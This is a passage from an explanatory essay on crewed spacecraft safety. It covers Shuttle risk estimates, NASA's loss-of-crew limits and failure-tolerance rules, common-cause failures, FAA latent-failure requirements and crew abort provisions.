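| 2003–2010 | Full risk assessments after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, made the gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates famous. In an appendix to the commission's report, he pointed out that if the chance of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per launch, NASA could launch one every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

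NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. So the record practically rules out the managers' figure and fits the engineers' well, but two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely. Even if the risk had been the same on every flight, the record would be consistent with anything from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

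The Shuttle's risk changed over time. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the final Shuttle risk model, which included everything NASA had learned from both accidents, to the vehicle as it had been at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues give the resulting risk as 1 in 12 for the first flight. The report on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. By this reckoning, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

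If the hindsight figures are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without losing a crew was only about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or a model built after two accidents may overstate how likely they were. Either way, 24 successes in a row were weak evidence of safety. Benjamin and colleagues cite research arguing that this run made NASA so confident that it fine-tuned the design until it broke.

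Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps. It barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and then dropped after each accident revealed them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, because more debris hit the Shuttle. That change began to affect flights at the end of 1998, the year of the most optimistic formal risk estimate since 1982.

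Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk assessment just before the Challenger launch would have put the risk at about a fifth of its actual value. Engineers already knew that the booster's O-ring seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, so NASA could have included both dangers in a model, but it would have assigned them probabilities that were far too low.

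### Allowing for unknown risks

Real accident rates have exceeded calculated ones in nuclear power as well as in spaceflight. The first detailed risk assessment of US nuclear reactors predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with a worldwide record of about one per 5,000 years. Two of the three accidents behind that record were caused by something the assessment had left out. Rockets also fail most often when they are new. Among the launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues examined, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches.

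Their proposed solution is a margin. If experience suggests that the real risk of a new vehicle will be five times the calculated risk, the calculated risk should be no more than a fifth of the threshold. The size of the margin depends on the program:

- A new vehicle that uses familiar technology, and whose managers put safety before cost and schedule, should assume that the unknown risk is about as large as the known risk.
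- A vehicle with new technology, significant time pressure, a hierarchical management, and cost or schedule on a par with safety should assume that the unknown risk is about four times the known risk.
- In the worst case, a rushed program that puts safety well below cost or schedule, the unknown risk could be nine times the known risk.
- After about 125 flights with no sign of further improvement, a program can drop the margin.

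For a threshold of 1 in 270, the first of these would require a calculated risk of 1 in 540, and the second 1 in 1,350. Demo-2's 1 in 276 would not have come close to meeting either requirement, unless it already included an allowance for unknown risks.

The ratios are rough estimates based on a handful of vehicles, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of analyzing the same launch data give significantly higher or lower failure rates for new rockets. A program would also have to admit it was rushed before giving itself a large margin. But using no margin amounts to assuming that the unknown risks are negligible, and the history makes this the least plausible choice. In its annual report for 2014, the safety panel warned that the actual risk of the Space Launch System and Orion could be significantly higher than the "advertised" risk, and called for a healthy margin. NASA's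 2023 standard requires analysts to consider uncertainty when they compare an estimate with its limit, but that clause does not require such a margin.

### Why NASA does not accept the number alone

Because of this history, NASA holds that a calculated probability cannot by itself show that a system is safe. The standard's reason is that the methods rely on uncertain assumptions. Groen, writing from inside NASA's safety office, argues more specifically that most of the risk in a new design comes from things nobody has yet checked properly, and that many of the resulting accidents are impossible to model explicitly. A risk assessment is therefore best at measuring the risk of random part failures, which account for relatively little of the danger on a vehicle's first flights.

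So meeting the probabilistic requirement can be only one part of the case for a vehicle. Like the deep-space rules, the standard also covers the main risks, the level of failure tolerance, and how well the crew's means of survival would work in the conditions and time available. The estimate also needs support from ground and flight tests. Groen expected that decisions to accept a system would depend strongly on these other methods.

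Dezfuli and colleagues still think the calculation works well for finding combinations of failures that spread through a system in ways the designers can trace, and for comparing one design with another. An error that affects two designs equally does little harm to a comparison between them, but it directly changes the total that NASA compares with a limit.

### When an estimate misses its limit

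An estimate over the limit does not automatically end a program. Dezfuli and colleagues describe two remedies for a vehicle that has not yet been built. Engineers can change the design or add controls to reduce the known risks. They can also address the unknown risks, which justifies a smaller margin. If analysts discover a new danger after the vehicle is built and the estimate rises above the limit, the program must find ways to reduce the risk and then repeat the analysis.

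Commercial Crew faced this problem for years. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that, at a meeting before the first test flights, a member of the safety panel called the loss-of-crew estimates the program's "number one safety-related concern" because neither company had reached the required 1 in 270. The article gives the Shuttle's figure at retirement as 1 in 90, so NASA was asking for a vehicle three times as safe. A NASA manager later said she expected the companies to meet the requirement "or come close to" it, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. Both companies eventually said they believed they could meet it.

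GAO recommended that NASA's program decide and document, before the certification review, how it would determine its tolerance for the risk of losing a crew. NASA partially agreed, replying that the program was ultimately accountable for ensuring that the vehicles met the 1-in-270 requirement. NASA later recorded that both vehicles met it.

A finding that a company "met the requirement" does not show how the estimate improved. A company can lower the number by making its vehicle safer or by replacing cautious assumptions with better-supported ones. The second method is legitimate when new test data justify it, but it does not reduce the danger to the crew. Before flying on Demo-2, the astronauts told reporters that they understood and accepted the risks of a new spacecraft, and, according to SpaceNews, they did not believe that a single number could express those risks.

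## Why redundancy and calculated risk can disagree

The invented capsule with ten pairs of units passed the single-failure rule and still lost its crew on one launch in 40, even though its units failed independently. In real spacecraft, a single cause can also disable both units in a pair, as when two valves from the same batch have the same flaw or one leak soaks both circuit boards. Because of these common-cause failures, backups usually reduce risk by less than multiplying the individual failure probabilities suggests.

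### The arithmetic of shared failures

The beta-factor model is a simple way of including common causes in a calculation. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each unit's failures, called beta, come from causes that disable every unit at once. The remaining failures strike one unit at a time. If a unit fails with probability q, the probability of a shared failure is βq and the probability of a separate failure is (1 − β)q. A system with n identical units fails if the shared cause occurs or if all n units fail separately:

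P(n) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

Suppose each unit fails with probability 0.01 and a tenth of failures disable all units together. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.001, and the probability that a given unit fails separately is 0.009.

- One unit fails with probability 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01.
- Two units both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108.
- Three units all fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.00100.

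The first backup cuts the risk about ninefold, and the second cuts the remaining risk by about 7%. More identical units would barely help, because the risk can't fall below the 0.001 probability that a common cause disables them all. A calculation that ignored common causes would give one failure in a million for three units, which is too low by a factor of a thousand.

The result depends heavily on beta:

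| Share of failures with a common cause | One unit: failures per million uses | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 30% | 10,000 | 3,049 | 3,000 |

Reducing the shared fraction can therefore lower the risk more than adding a unit. With two units, halving beta from 10% to 5% lowers the risk by 45%, while adding a third unit lowers it by 7%. A third unit helps more when the units are unreliable. If each fails one time in ten and beta is still 10%, a third unit lowers the risk by about 40%.

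The same correction makes the calculated risk for the ten-pair capsule much higher. If a tenth of its failures have a common cause, the crew dies on about one launch in 15, even though the capsule still has two units for every function.

This model is crude. A real shared cause might disable only two of three units, and the third is then worth more than the formula implies. Beta is also hard to estimate, because shared failures are often too rare for a test program to provide a good value.

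### What NASA found for launchers

Real rockets seem to show a similar pattern. In the 2000s, engineers on the Constellation program looked at historical data on launchers while working under an older version of the failure rule, which started from tolerance of two failures. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 2011 slide deck, reports that in some cases, tolerating one failure instead of none improved reliability markedly, but tolerating two instead of one improved it very little.

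NASA gives no figures for this finding and does not attribute it to common causes, so it may have another explanation. Suppose one launch in 50 ends in an explosion that backups can't prevent, and the rocket also needs a working guidance unit, each of which fails on one launch in 100. If the units fail independently, the total risk is about 30,000 losses per million launches with one guidance unit, 20,100 with two, and 20,001 with three. The first backup removes a third of the total risk, but the second removes only about half of one percent of what remains, because almost all of that risk comes from explosions. So the launcher finding fits the beta-factor model, but it would also fit a launcher whose units had no common causes of failure.

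Under either explanation, once a rocket system has one backup, extra mass or money will probably do more good elsewhere. This is less clear for a spacecraft that stays up for weeks, because the backup has to keep working for much longer after the first unit fails. When Orion's designers cut its weight, they kept key high-risk systems, including the avionics, able to tolerate two failures.

### What a backup costs

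A backup adds weight, uses power, and needs testing and maintenance. It also needs equipment to detect that a unit has failed, select which unit to rely on, and switch over, and that equipment can fail too. In the example with a beta of 10%, the third unit prevents about 80 failures per million uses. If the extra switching equipment would disable all three units more often than that, adding the third unit makes the system less reliable.

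Protecting against human error can create new problems. In 2003, NASA required its crewed vehicles to tolerate two human errors of any type, including failures to act. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, the Crew Office, which represents the astronauts, objected that similar protections on the International Space Station were "over-bearing" in places and did little for safety. It argued that inadvertent actions were the main problem, and that guarding against other errors made a system more complicated and prone to different mistakes. NASA narrowed the requirement to inadvertent actions in 2005.

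### What a different kind of backup adds

Dissimilar redundancy reduces the fraction of failures that disable both units, so a backup of a different design can be worth having even if it is less reliable than the primary. Suppose the primary fails once in 100 uses and the backup fails five times in 100, but only 1% of the primary's failures also disable the backup. The two will fail together about 600 times per million uses, compared with 1,081 times for two copies of the primary.

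NASA makes the same point without numbers. When a critical system fails because of conditions nobody anticipated, an identical backup may well fail the same way. NASA's examples of a different kind of backup include batteries that take over if the primary electrical system fails.

The disadvantage is that the program has to develop, test and maintain two designs instead of one, and train people to use both. Each design also gets less use, so its flaws take longer to appear. And if both teams work from the same mistaken requirement, they may build that mistake into both designs.

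### Two teams, two answers on backup software

Software is the extreme case of common-cause failure. When identical computers run the same program, beta for software errors is close to 1, so a second computer gives little protection against them. The Space Shuttle had four such computers. NASA worried that one software error could stop all four, so it added a fifth with independently written ascent and reentry software, which the crew could switch to.

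According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, NASA made this idea a general requirement in 2003, so any new crewed vehicle would need independently developed backup software during launch and entry. The Orbital Space Plane, a proposed crew vehicle, would have flown on existing Atlas V and Delta IV rockets, which had no such backup, so the program proposed two alternatives. One was to let the spacecraft's own guidance system steer the rocket if necessary. The other was to follow the Boeing 777 airliner, which runs nearly the same source code on different processors, using different compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions). This protects against a flaw in a processor or compiler, but any mistake in the source code would still be in every copy. NASA accepted both options in 2005.

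Constellation then studied the question again, and its two main vehicle projects reached opposite conclusions. The team for Ares, the rocket, decided against backup flight software because the flight was brief, the code was relatively small and simple, and the team considered its coding techniques good enough to keep the risk low. The team judged the remaining risk too small to justify a backup, which would have required 20–40% of the "primary load". That term seems to mean the effort that went into the main software.

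The Orion team decided that the capsule did need a backup, with different hardware as well as different software, because in some phases of flight the crew could not wait for the main software to recover. These phases were ascent, the return from orbit through to landing, and certain maneuvers in space, such as one of the engine burns that sends the capsule home from the Moon. The backup only had to keep the crew alive through the crisis, because the team assumed that the main software could be restored afterwards. Orion would also have had manual controls that let the crew breathe, communicate and manage critical power without a computer, and the team planned manual controls for an emergency entry.

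The two decisions are compatible because Orion would fly for far longer than Ares and in more varied conditions. A crew could also escape a failing Ares by aborting in Orion but would have no other vehicle if Orion failed, though NASA does not list this among its reasons.

The Ares argument is the weaker of the two. A short flight gives good protection against errors that build up over time, but little against an error that appears at a particular event, such as stage separation, which happens once however long the flight lasts. The argument also depends on a judgment that serious errors were unlikely, which is hard to verify for complex software. Orion's approach still works if that judgment is wrong, as long as the backup does not share the error and the switch to it works. The Ares decision was never tested with a crew on board because the government cancelled Constellation first.

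In 2008, NASA replaced its absolute requirement for redundant flight software with the current requirement to limit the damage from dangerous software behavior.

### The case for a reliability requirement alone

According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, failure tolerance is the most debated human-rating requirement. Some people want full tolerance of two failures. Others think NASA should drop the failure-tolerance rule and set only a reliability requirement. Designers could then use any combination of backups, better parts and larger margins that brought the calculated risk below the limit.

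The main argument that redundancy and calculated risk can disagree is that the failure rule ignores how likely each failure is. For example, a capsule might have a valve with no backup, whose failure kills the crew once in 100,000 flights. It might also have two pumps that each fail on 3 flights in 100 for unrelated reasons, so both fail, killing the crew, on 900 flights per million. The designer has enough spare mass for only one change. Adding a second valve would save at most 10 crews per million flights, while making each pump fail a third as often would save 800. The failure rule requires the second valve unless the program gets an exemption, and the pumps already satisfy it. A designer who had to meet only a probability limit would improve the pumps instead.

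NASA replies that some prescription remains appropriate because of the "inability to validate reliability driven analysis". The agency doesn't elaborate in the slides, but the beta-factor example shows how serious the problem is. Two units that each fail once in 100 uses would fail together 100 times per million uses if their failures were independent, but more than 1,000 times if a tenth of failures had a common cause. Engineers can measure how often one unit fails with a few hundred tests, but they know less about the rate of shared failures, which affects the estimate most. Confirming that shared failures happen less than once in 1,000 uses would again take about 3,000 runs of the whole pair without one.

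The failure rule is much easier to check. A test engineer can switch off one unit and see whether the other takes over. A working backup also protects the crew when the first unit fails for a reason nobody has thought of. Suppose engineers believe a part fails once in 10,000 flights, but an unknown flaw makes it fail once in 100. Without a backup, the real risk is a hundred times the estimate. Adding a backup that also fails once in 100 flights, but does not share the flaw, brings the risk back to 1 in 10,000.

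But this protection is limited, because someone still has to list the failures that the design should tolerate, and can leave one out. The test with the switch shows that a backup can take over from a dead unit, but not whether a single flaw could disable both. A probabilistic model can include a common cause that engineers know about and estimate its probability. The model still omits any risk they did not think of, and such risks made up most of the total on the early Shuttle flights.

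I find NASA's reply a convincing reason to keep a failure-tolerance rule alongside the calculated risk, but it does not show that the minimum should be one failure, or that it should be the same for every function. In the slides, NASA concludes that engineers should consider failure tolerance together with reliability predictions and the goals of the mission, which accepts a good part of the critics' argument.

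### How civil aviation combines the two

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, also has both kinds of requirement. Its rule for the systems of large airplanes, which it revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that every "catastrophic failure condition" be extremely improbable and that none result from a single failure. Such a condition would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane.

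The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains that manufacturers must assume any single part can fail on any flight, and may not use a low probability to dismiss the possibility. The only exception is a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen.

The FAA also counts a set of failures as one failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. The pair of units with a known common cause would therefore break the aviation rule, even if that cause occurs only once in 1,000 uses. The aircraft manufacturer Bombardier asked the FAA to limit the definition of a single failure to one component. The FAA refused, because it wants manufacturers to treat a common-mode failure of several components as a single failure.

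Engineers use three kinds of study to support a claim of independence. They check each zone of the airplane for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They consider outside events that could affect several systems at once, such as a bird strike, a burst tire or lightning. They also look for shared errors in specification, manufacturing and maintenance. These studies make the single-failure rule more demanding than a count of units, but the rule still can't cover a common cause that engineers miss in all three.

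"Extremely improbable" means nobody expects the condition to occur during the operational life of all airplanes of that type. The numerical guideline is about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA traces this number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the airplane's systems, which gave a limit of one in 10 million. Checking the total against every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion.

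The aviation limit therefore applies to one failure condition at a time, whereas NASA's loss-of-crew probability covers a whole mission or phase. NASA's approach is better for identifying a vehicle with many small dangers that add up. The aviation approach is easier to apply to one system, but it controls the total risk only if the assumption about 100 conditions is roughly right.

Nobody can directly verify a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, because a fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because service experience suggests that the whole method, including the single-failure rule, produces acceptable safety. It also warns that meeting the limit in a calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Airlines provide far more evidence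 about accident rates than 135 Shuttle flights could, yet the FAA still does not rely on probability alone. This counts somewhat against the idea that NASA could drop its failure rule if it had more data.

The 2024 revision did give manufacturers more freedom in one area, thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow an airplane after landing and can be disastrous if they open in flight. Manufacturers previously had to show that the airplane would remain controllable if this happened, although the FAA had approved many designs on other grounds. They can now instead show that the reverser is extremely unlikely to open in flight, which the FAA calls a "reliability option." Air Tech Consulting objected, citing three recent incidents, but the FAA replied that no reverser had opened in any of them. Even under this option, no single failure may open the reverser in flight.

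The FAA also makes exceptions and, like NASA, applies other requirements to them. Separate rules cover bursting engine rotors, debris from propellers and jammed flight controls. The agency excluded jams from this rule's probability limits because it considered numerical probabilities for them impractical.

### Hidden failures

The largest addition in the 2024 rule concerns latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. If an airplane's backup has failed unnoticed, one more failure can destroy the airplane. According to the FAA, its earlier regulations did not prevent the certification of a design with this weakness.

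Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. If they can't, they must minimize how long such a failure could last. (They are excused if the system would meet its probability limit even with the hidden failure already present.) There are stricter requirements where two failures together would be catastrophic and either of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things, on top of meeting the usual limit of one in a billion:

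- Further fault tolerance would be impractical.
- Once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", or no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The combined probability of the hidden failures that could pair with any one active failure is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The extra limits matter because an airplane can be dangerous even when its average risk is low. All four designs in the following table have the same average risk of one in a billion per flight hour. The first two pairs of numbers come from the FAA and the other two are invented.

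| Chance that the backup has failed unnoticed | Chance per hour that the primary fails | Result, if more fault tolerance is impractical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Pass |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Pass |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Fail, because too many airplanes fly with a dead backup |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Fail, because an airplane with a dead backup is too dangerous |

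The probability of a hidden failure depends on how often somebody checks for it. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours, it needs a check every 100 hours to keep the chance of an undetected failure within 1 in 1,000. But the FAA accepts longer intervals where frequent checks would mean complicated work beside the runway, because a mechanic might make a mistake worse than the original problem. It prefers automatic monitoring where it is practical and reliable.

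In 2022, the FAA proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to significant latent failures in general, except where this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, argued that the limit would be burdensome to apply to catastrophes that need three or more failures. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it as a requirement only for catastrophes that need just two failures. This brought the rule close to the European one, which had been in place since January 2020, so manufacturers that sell in both markets faced little extra cost.

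Spacecraft have the same problem on long missions. Suppose a capsule docks at the space station for 210 days with a backup that fails unnoticed once every 100,000 hours on average. If nobody checks the backup during the stay, about 1 crew in 20 will start for home without a working one. Those crews would have no way of knowing that their capsule no longer met the single-failure rule it passed when NASA certified it.

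## Crew abort as a separate requirement

Redundancy and well-made parts can prevent a rocket from failing. An abort gives the crew a chance to survive if the rocket fails anyway. NASA requires both, so a program can't leave out redundancy because it has a good abort system, or leave out the abort system because its rocket is very reliable.

### The rule for launch

NASA requires that a crew be able to abort at any point between the launch pad and orbit if the rocket loses all thrust or can no longer control its attitude or flight path. The spacecraft must then separate from the rocket and bring the crew back to Earth. Before launch, the crew must also be able to get out and reach a safe place without help.

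Either scenario can have many causes. A rocket can lose thrust because a pump bursts, a valve sticks or a computer sends the wrong command, and the same abort protects the crew in each case. An abort system can therefore save people from a failure that nobody predicted. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, some users of the rules mistook the two scenarios for a complete list of what the system should monitor. Other failures are just as likely, and the system has to monitor for them too.

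The system must start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person may not have time to react. Each program chooses what to measure to detect this. The crew and the controllers on the ground must also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The crew must normally be able to override an automatic abort, as with other high-level automation.

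Some rockets carry explosives so that safety officials can destroy the rocket if it threatens people on the ground. On those rockets, the destruct command must also start an abort, and the system must delay the explosion until the capsule has had time to escape.

Automatic systems can also abort a healthy flight, which is dangerous. Suppose false alarms cause an abort on 1 launch in 200, and 1 in 20 of these aborts kills the crew. False alarms would then kill one crew every 4,000 launches on average. Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real failures. NASA acknowledges that no system can detect every catastrophic failure in advance or guarantee survival, and says the abort system should give the crew "the best possible chance".

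### Why an ascent abort does not count as failure tolerance

A program can't count an ascent abort towards failure tolerance, but it can count one in the loss-of-crew calculation. The catastrophic event has already happened by the time a capsule separates from an exploding rocket, but no crew is lost if everyone escapes unharmed.

Under NASA's 2003 rules, a program could not use emergency systems such as crew escape to satisfy the failure-tolerance requirement, but it could take them into account in reducing the probability of loss of life.

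Ending an orbital mission early can count as failure tolerance, because it prevents the catastrophe. For example, if one of a capsule's two cooling units fails, the crew can return to Earth using the other.

The rules were less clear between 2005 and 2008, when they did not allow emergency equipment to count as a backup but did not specifically exclude aborts. The Ares rocket therefore had either three or four parallel sets of avionics, the electronics that guide and control it, depending on whether its engineers counted an abort as one of the backups. In a 2008 revision, NASA explicitly excluded ascent aborts and lowered the minimum level of failure tolerance, and Ares settled on three sets.

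### What an abort does to the calculated risk

Abort effectiveness is the probability that the crew survive, given a failure that calls for an abort. Leaving aside false alarms, the loss-of-crew probability for ascent is:

launcher failure probability × (1 − abort effectiveness)

If a launcher fails on 1 launch in 100 and the abort system saves the crew in 90% of those failures, the crew dies on 1 launch in 1,000. If the abort system saves them in only 50% of failures, the crew dies on 1 launch in 200.

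| Abort effectiveness | Loss of crew if the launcher fails 1 time in 100 | Loss of crew if it fails 1 time in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No abort system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
| 80% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

With a limit of 1 in 500 for ascent, the less reliable launcher passes comfortably if abort is 90% effective, only just passes at 80%, and fails badly at 50%. Raising abort effectiveness from 90% to 95% would reduce the risk as much as halving the rocket's failure rate.

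The calculation therefore lets a program make up for a less reliable rocket with a better abort system, or the reverse. The deterministic rules limit both trades. If NASA counted aborts as failure tolerance, a rocket with no backups could pass the single-failure rule, because the capsule would usually escape when something broke. If aborts worked 90% of the time, one in ten of those failures would still kill everyone on board.

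A launcher that fails only 1 time in 1,000 but has no abort system has a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 1,000, the same as a launcher that fails 1 time in 100 and has a 90% effective abort. NASA's rules forbid the design without an abort even though the calculated risks are equal. One good reason is that the calculation may have left something out. If engineers have overlooked a danger that destroys another 4 rockets in every 1,000 launches, the risk without an abort rises to 5 in 1,000, or 1 in 200. The risk with the abort rises to only 1.4 in 1,000, or about 1 in 714, if the abort works equally well against the new danger.

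### Why abort effectiveness is hard to establish

An abort system's chance of saving the crew depends on how the rocket fails, how much warning the crew gets, and how fast and high they are at the time. Engineers therefore can't measure it once and use the result for any rocket. In this invented example, the same capsule flies on two rockets that each fail 1 time in 100.

| How the rocket fails | Chance that the crew survive | Share of rocket A's failures | Share of rocket B's failures |
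|---|---|---|---|
| The engines shut down | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| The rocket loses control | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| The rocket explodes with little warning | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall abort effectiveness | | 91% | 81% |

Rocket A loses about 9 crews in 10,000 launches and rocket B about 19. They have identical abort systems and fail equally often, but more of B's failures are explosions. To estimate how often an abort will save the crew, engineers therefore need to know how a new rocket will fail, which is what they know least about before it has flown much.

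They also need to know what conditions the capsule will face as it escapes, such as the pressure wave and fragments from an explosion. The failure that destroys the rocket may also damage the sensors or wiring that the abort depends on. If so, multiplying the rocket's failure rate by the failure rate of an undamaged abort system underestimates the risk, just as multiplying the failure rates of redundant units does when they share a cause of failure.

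Engineers can't easily run enough tests to show that an abort system is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that an abort works at least 90% of the time, by counting successes alone, they would need 29 successful tests in a row, and to show 99% they would need 299. Each test would have to reproduce a realistic failure, and flight tests use up expensive hardware. Engineers therefore rely mostly on models, and NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment has a chapter on evaluating abort effectiveness. Small errors in these models matter, because if a model estimates that aborts work 95% of the time and the true figure is 85%, three times as many failures kill the crew as engineers expect.

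### From a number to named scenarios

The 1998 requirements from NASA's Johnson Space Center set two 0.99 thresholds for returning crews safely, according to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*. An escape system had to have a 0.99 probability of returning the crew safely after an in-flight failure, at any point from before launch until landing. Separately, the probability of returning every crew safely over the whole life of the program had to exceed 0.99, counting successful missions as well as aborts, escapes and safe havens.

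For a program of 100 flights to have a 0.99 chance of never losing a crew, the risk of losing the crew on each flight can be at most about 1 in 10,000. A launcher that fails 1 time in 100, with an escape system that works 99 times in 100, happens to have the same risk. The 1 in 10,000 limit is 20 times stricter than the 1 in 500 that NASA later allowed Commercial Crew for ascent alone.

NASA dropped the 99% requirement in 2003 because the conditions of an ascent abort were hard to quantify and studies for the Orbital Space Plane indicated that the figure was probably unachievable. The new rules required some combination of abort and escape during ascent, but did not specify which was better or how much of the ascent it had to cover. In other phases of flight, a program could omit both if thorough analyses showed that it could meet its crew survival requirements without them.

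In 2005 NASA went much further and required programs to ensure that the crew could survive any failure during ascent, including a catastrophic booster failure at any moment. The rules allowed no "black zones", the engineering term for periods when no abort is survivable. NASA's first preference was an abort in the normal landing craft, followed by escape in another part of the vehicle that could survive reentry. The last choice was to remove people from the vehicle, as with ejection seats.

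The Shuttle was one reason for the change. On paper, its crew could abort at almost any point in the ascent, but the aborts needed a certain number of main engines to keep running, and that number varied during the ascent. The aborts also relied on the failing vehicle, so they were no help if it broke up. NASA therefore required aborts to work without the main engines and after a loss of control, which in practice meant that the crew had to be able to separate from the rocket.

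The 2008 revision introduced the present wording, which requires abort capability from the pad to orbit for loss of thrust and loss of control. It removed the references to escape because every design that Constellation studied had a capsule that could separate from its rocket. It also stopped naming catastrophic booster failure. The 2008 text called its two scenarios a minimum list, a description that the current standard omits.

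The narrower rule is easier to verify. Engineers can test whether a capsule gets away from a rocket that has lost thrust, but they can't show that it would survive any booster failure at any moment. But the rule no longer names sudden explosions, which are among the hardest failures to survive. The system must still abort if it detects one coming, and analysts must still include explosions in the loss-of-crew estimate. So for the worst accidents, NASA now relies more on that estimate, even though it dropped the 1998 figure partly because abort effectiveness was hard to calculate.

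### The record of real aborts

NASA justifies its ascent abort requirement by citing three crewed launch vehicles that failed catastrophically on the pad or during ascent. The crew of the one Space Shuttle died, while the crews of the two Soyuz vehicles survived because of what NASA calls a robust abort system.

NASA gives no dates for the two Soyuz failures, but one is almost certainly that of September 1983, when a rocket caught fire on the pad shortly before launch. An escape rocket pulled the capsule and its two cosmonauts clear seconds before the explosion. The other is more likely the failure of April 1975, when the crew survived after two stages failed to separate properly, than that of October 2018, the best-known recent case. NASA's count probably leaves out the 2018 failure because the standard takes its requirements from a directive issued in 2017. In the 2018 failure, a side booster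 struck the rocket's core about two minutes after launch. The capsule separated automatically, and Aleksey Ovchinin and NASA's Nick Hague landed safely.

All three Soyuz aborts saved their crews. This is good evidence that an abort can work, but poor evidence of how often it does. A system that worked only 37% of the time would still have a 5% chance of three successes in a row. The aborts also happened in very different conditions (on the pad, about two minutes into flight, and nearly five minutes into flight), so they were hardly three tests of the same thing.

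The Challenger accident shows the danger of judging an abort system only by how complete its coverage looks on paper. NASA designed the Shuttle's abort options around the loss of main engines, but the accident began with a leak in a solid-fuel booster, and the crew had no way to separate from the vehicle in time.

### Where abort runs out

After launch, the crew has fewer ways to abort. From Earth orbit, a spacecraft must be able to leave orbit and land safely without help from the ground. On the way to the Moon and in lunar orbit, it must also be able to bring the crew back to Earth unaided. A return from the Moon takes days, so the spacecraft needs to keep the crew alive for that long after the failure.

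During a lunar landing, the lander must be able to abort its descent and do everything needed for a safe return to Earth. NASA lets each program decide how much of the descent this requirement covers. Full coverage is only a goal, so the standard permits black zones, periods when the crew cannot safely abort, during lunar descent, although NASA banned them during launch in 2005.

The crew leave the Moon in the same lander that brought them down, so if it can't take off, someone else has to rescue them. The standard has no abort requirement for lunar ascent, and the entry is marked "Reserved for potential future development". The only requirement under the lunar surface heading is that the crew can monitor an arriving uncrewed spacecraft and send it commands to prevent a catastrophe.

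In its March 2026 report on the landers, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had no way to rescue a stranded crew. Gizmodo's *Musk and Bezos Moon Landers Could Leave Artemis Astronauts Stranded* quotes the report's warning that "the crew will be lost" if the lander is disabled on the Moon or can't dock with the spacecraft waiting in lunar orbit. Daleo's *Watchdog* quotes the report as saying that NASA had "ruled out" developing a rescue capability for the early crewed missions. Spaceflight Now notes that Apollo's landing crews had no rescue available either.

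According to the website New Space Economy, NASA officials told the auditors that a rescue would need extra supplies, a rescue vehicle that NASA could assemble and launch quickly, and a safe place for the crew to wait. Keeping a spare Orion or lander ready would also be expensive.

In Earth orbit, NASA had rescue rockets and spacecraft ready during all the missions to Skylab, its 1970s space station, and during the last Shuttle flight to the Hubble telescope (The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). It had no such plans for Crew Dragon flights as of 2021. So NASA has treated rescue as a choice for each program, while requiring an abort capability.

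Orion might be able to rescue astronauts from a lander whose propulsion has failed permanently, but not if they are stuck on the surface, because Orion cannot land. In *Orion Capability to Rescue and Return Crew*, Prado Pino and Condon analyzed such a rescue for two astronauts and found what share of possible rescue paths would bring everyone home. They assumed that Orion would wait in a particular long, looping orbit around the Moon, which NASA no longer plans to use for the first landings.

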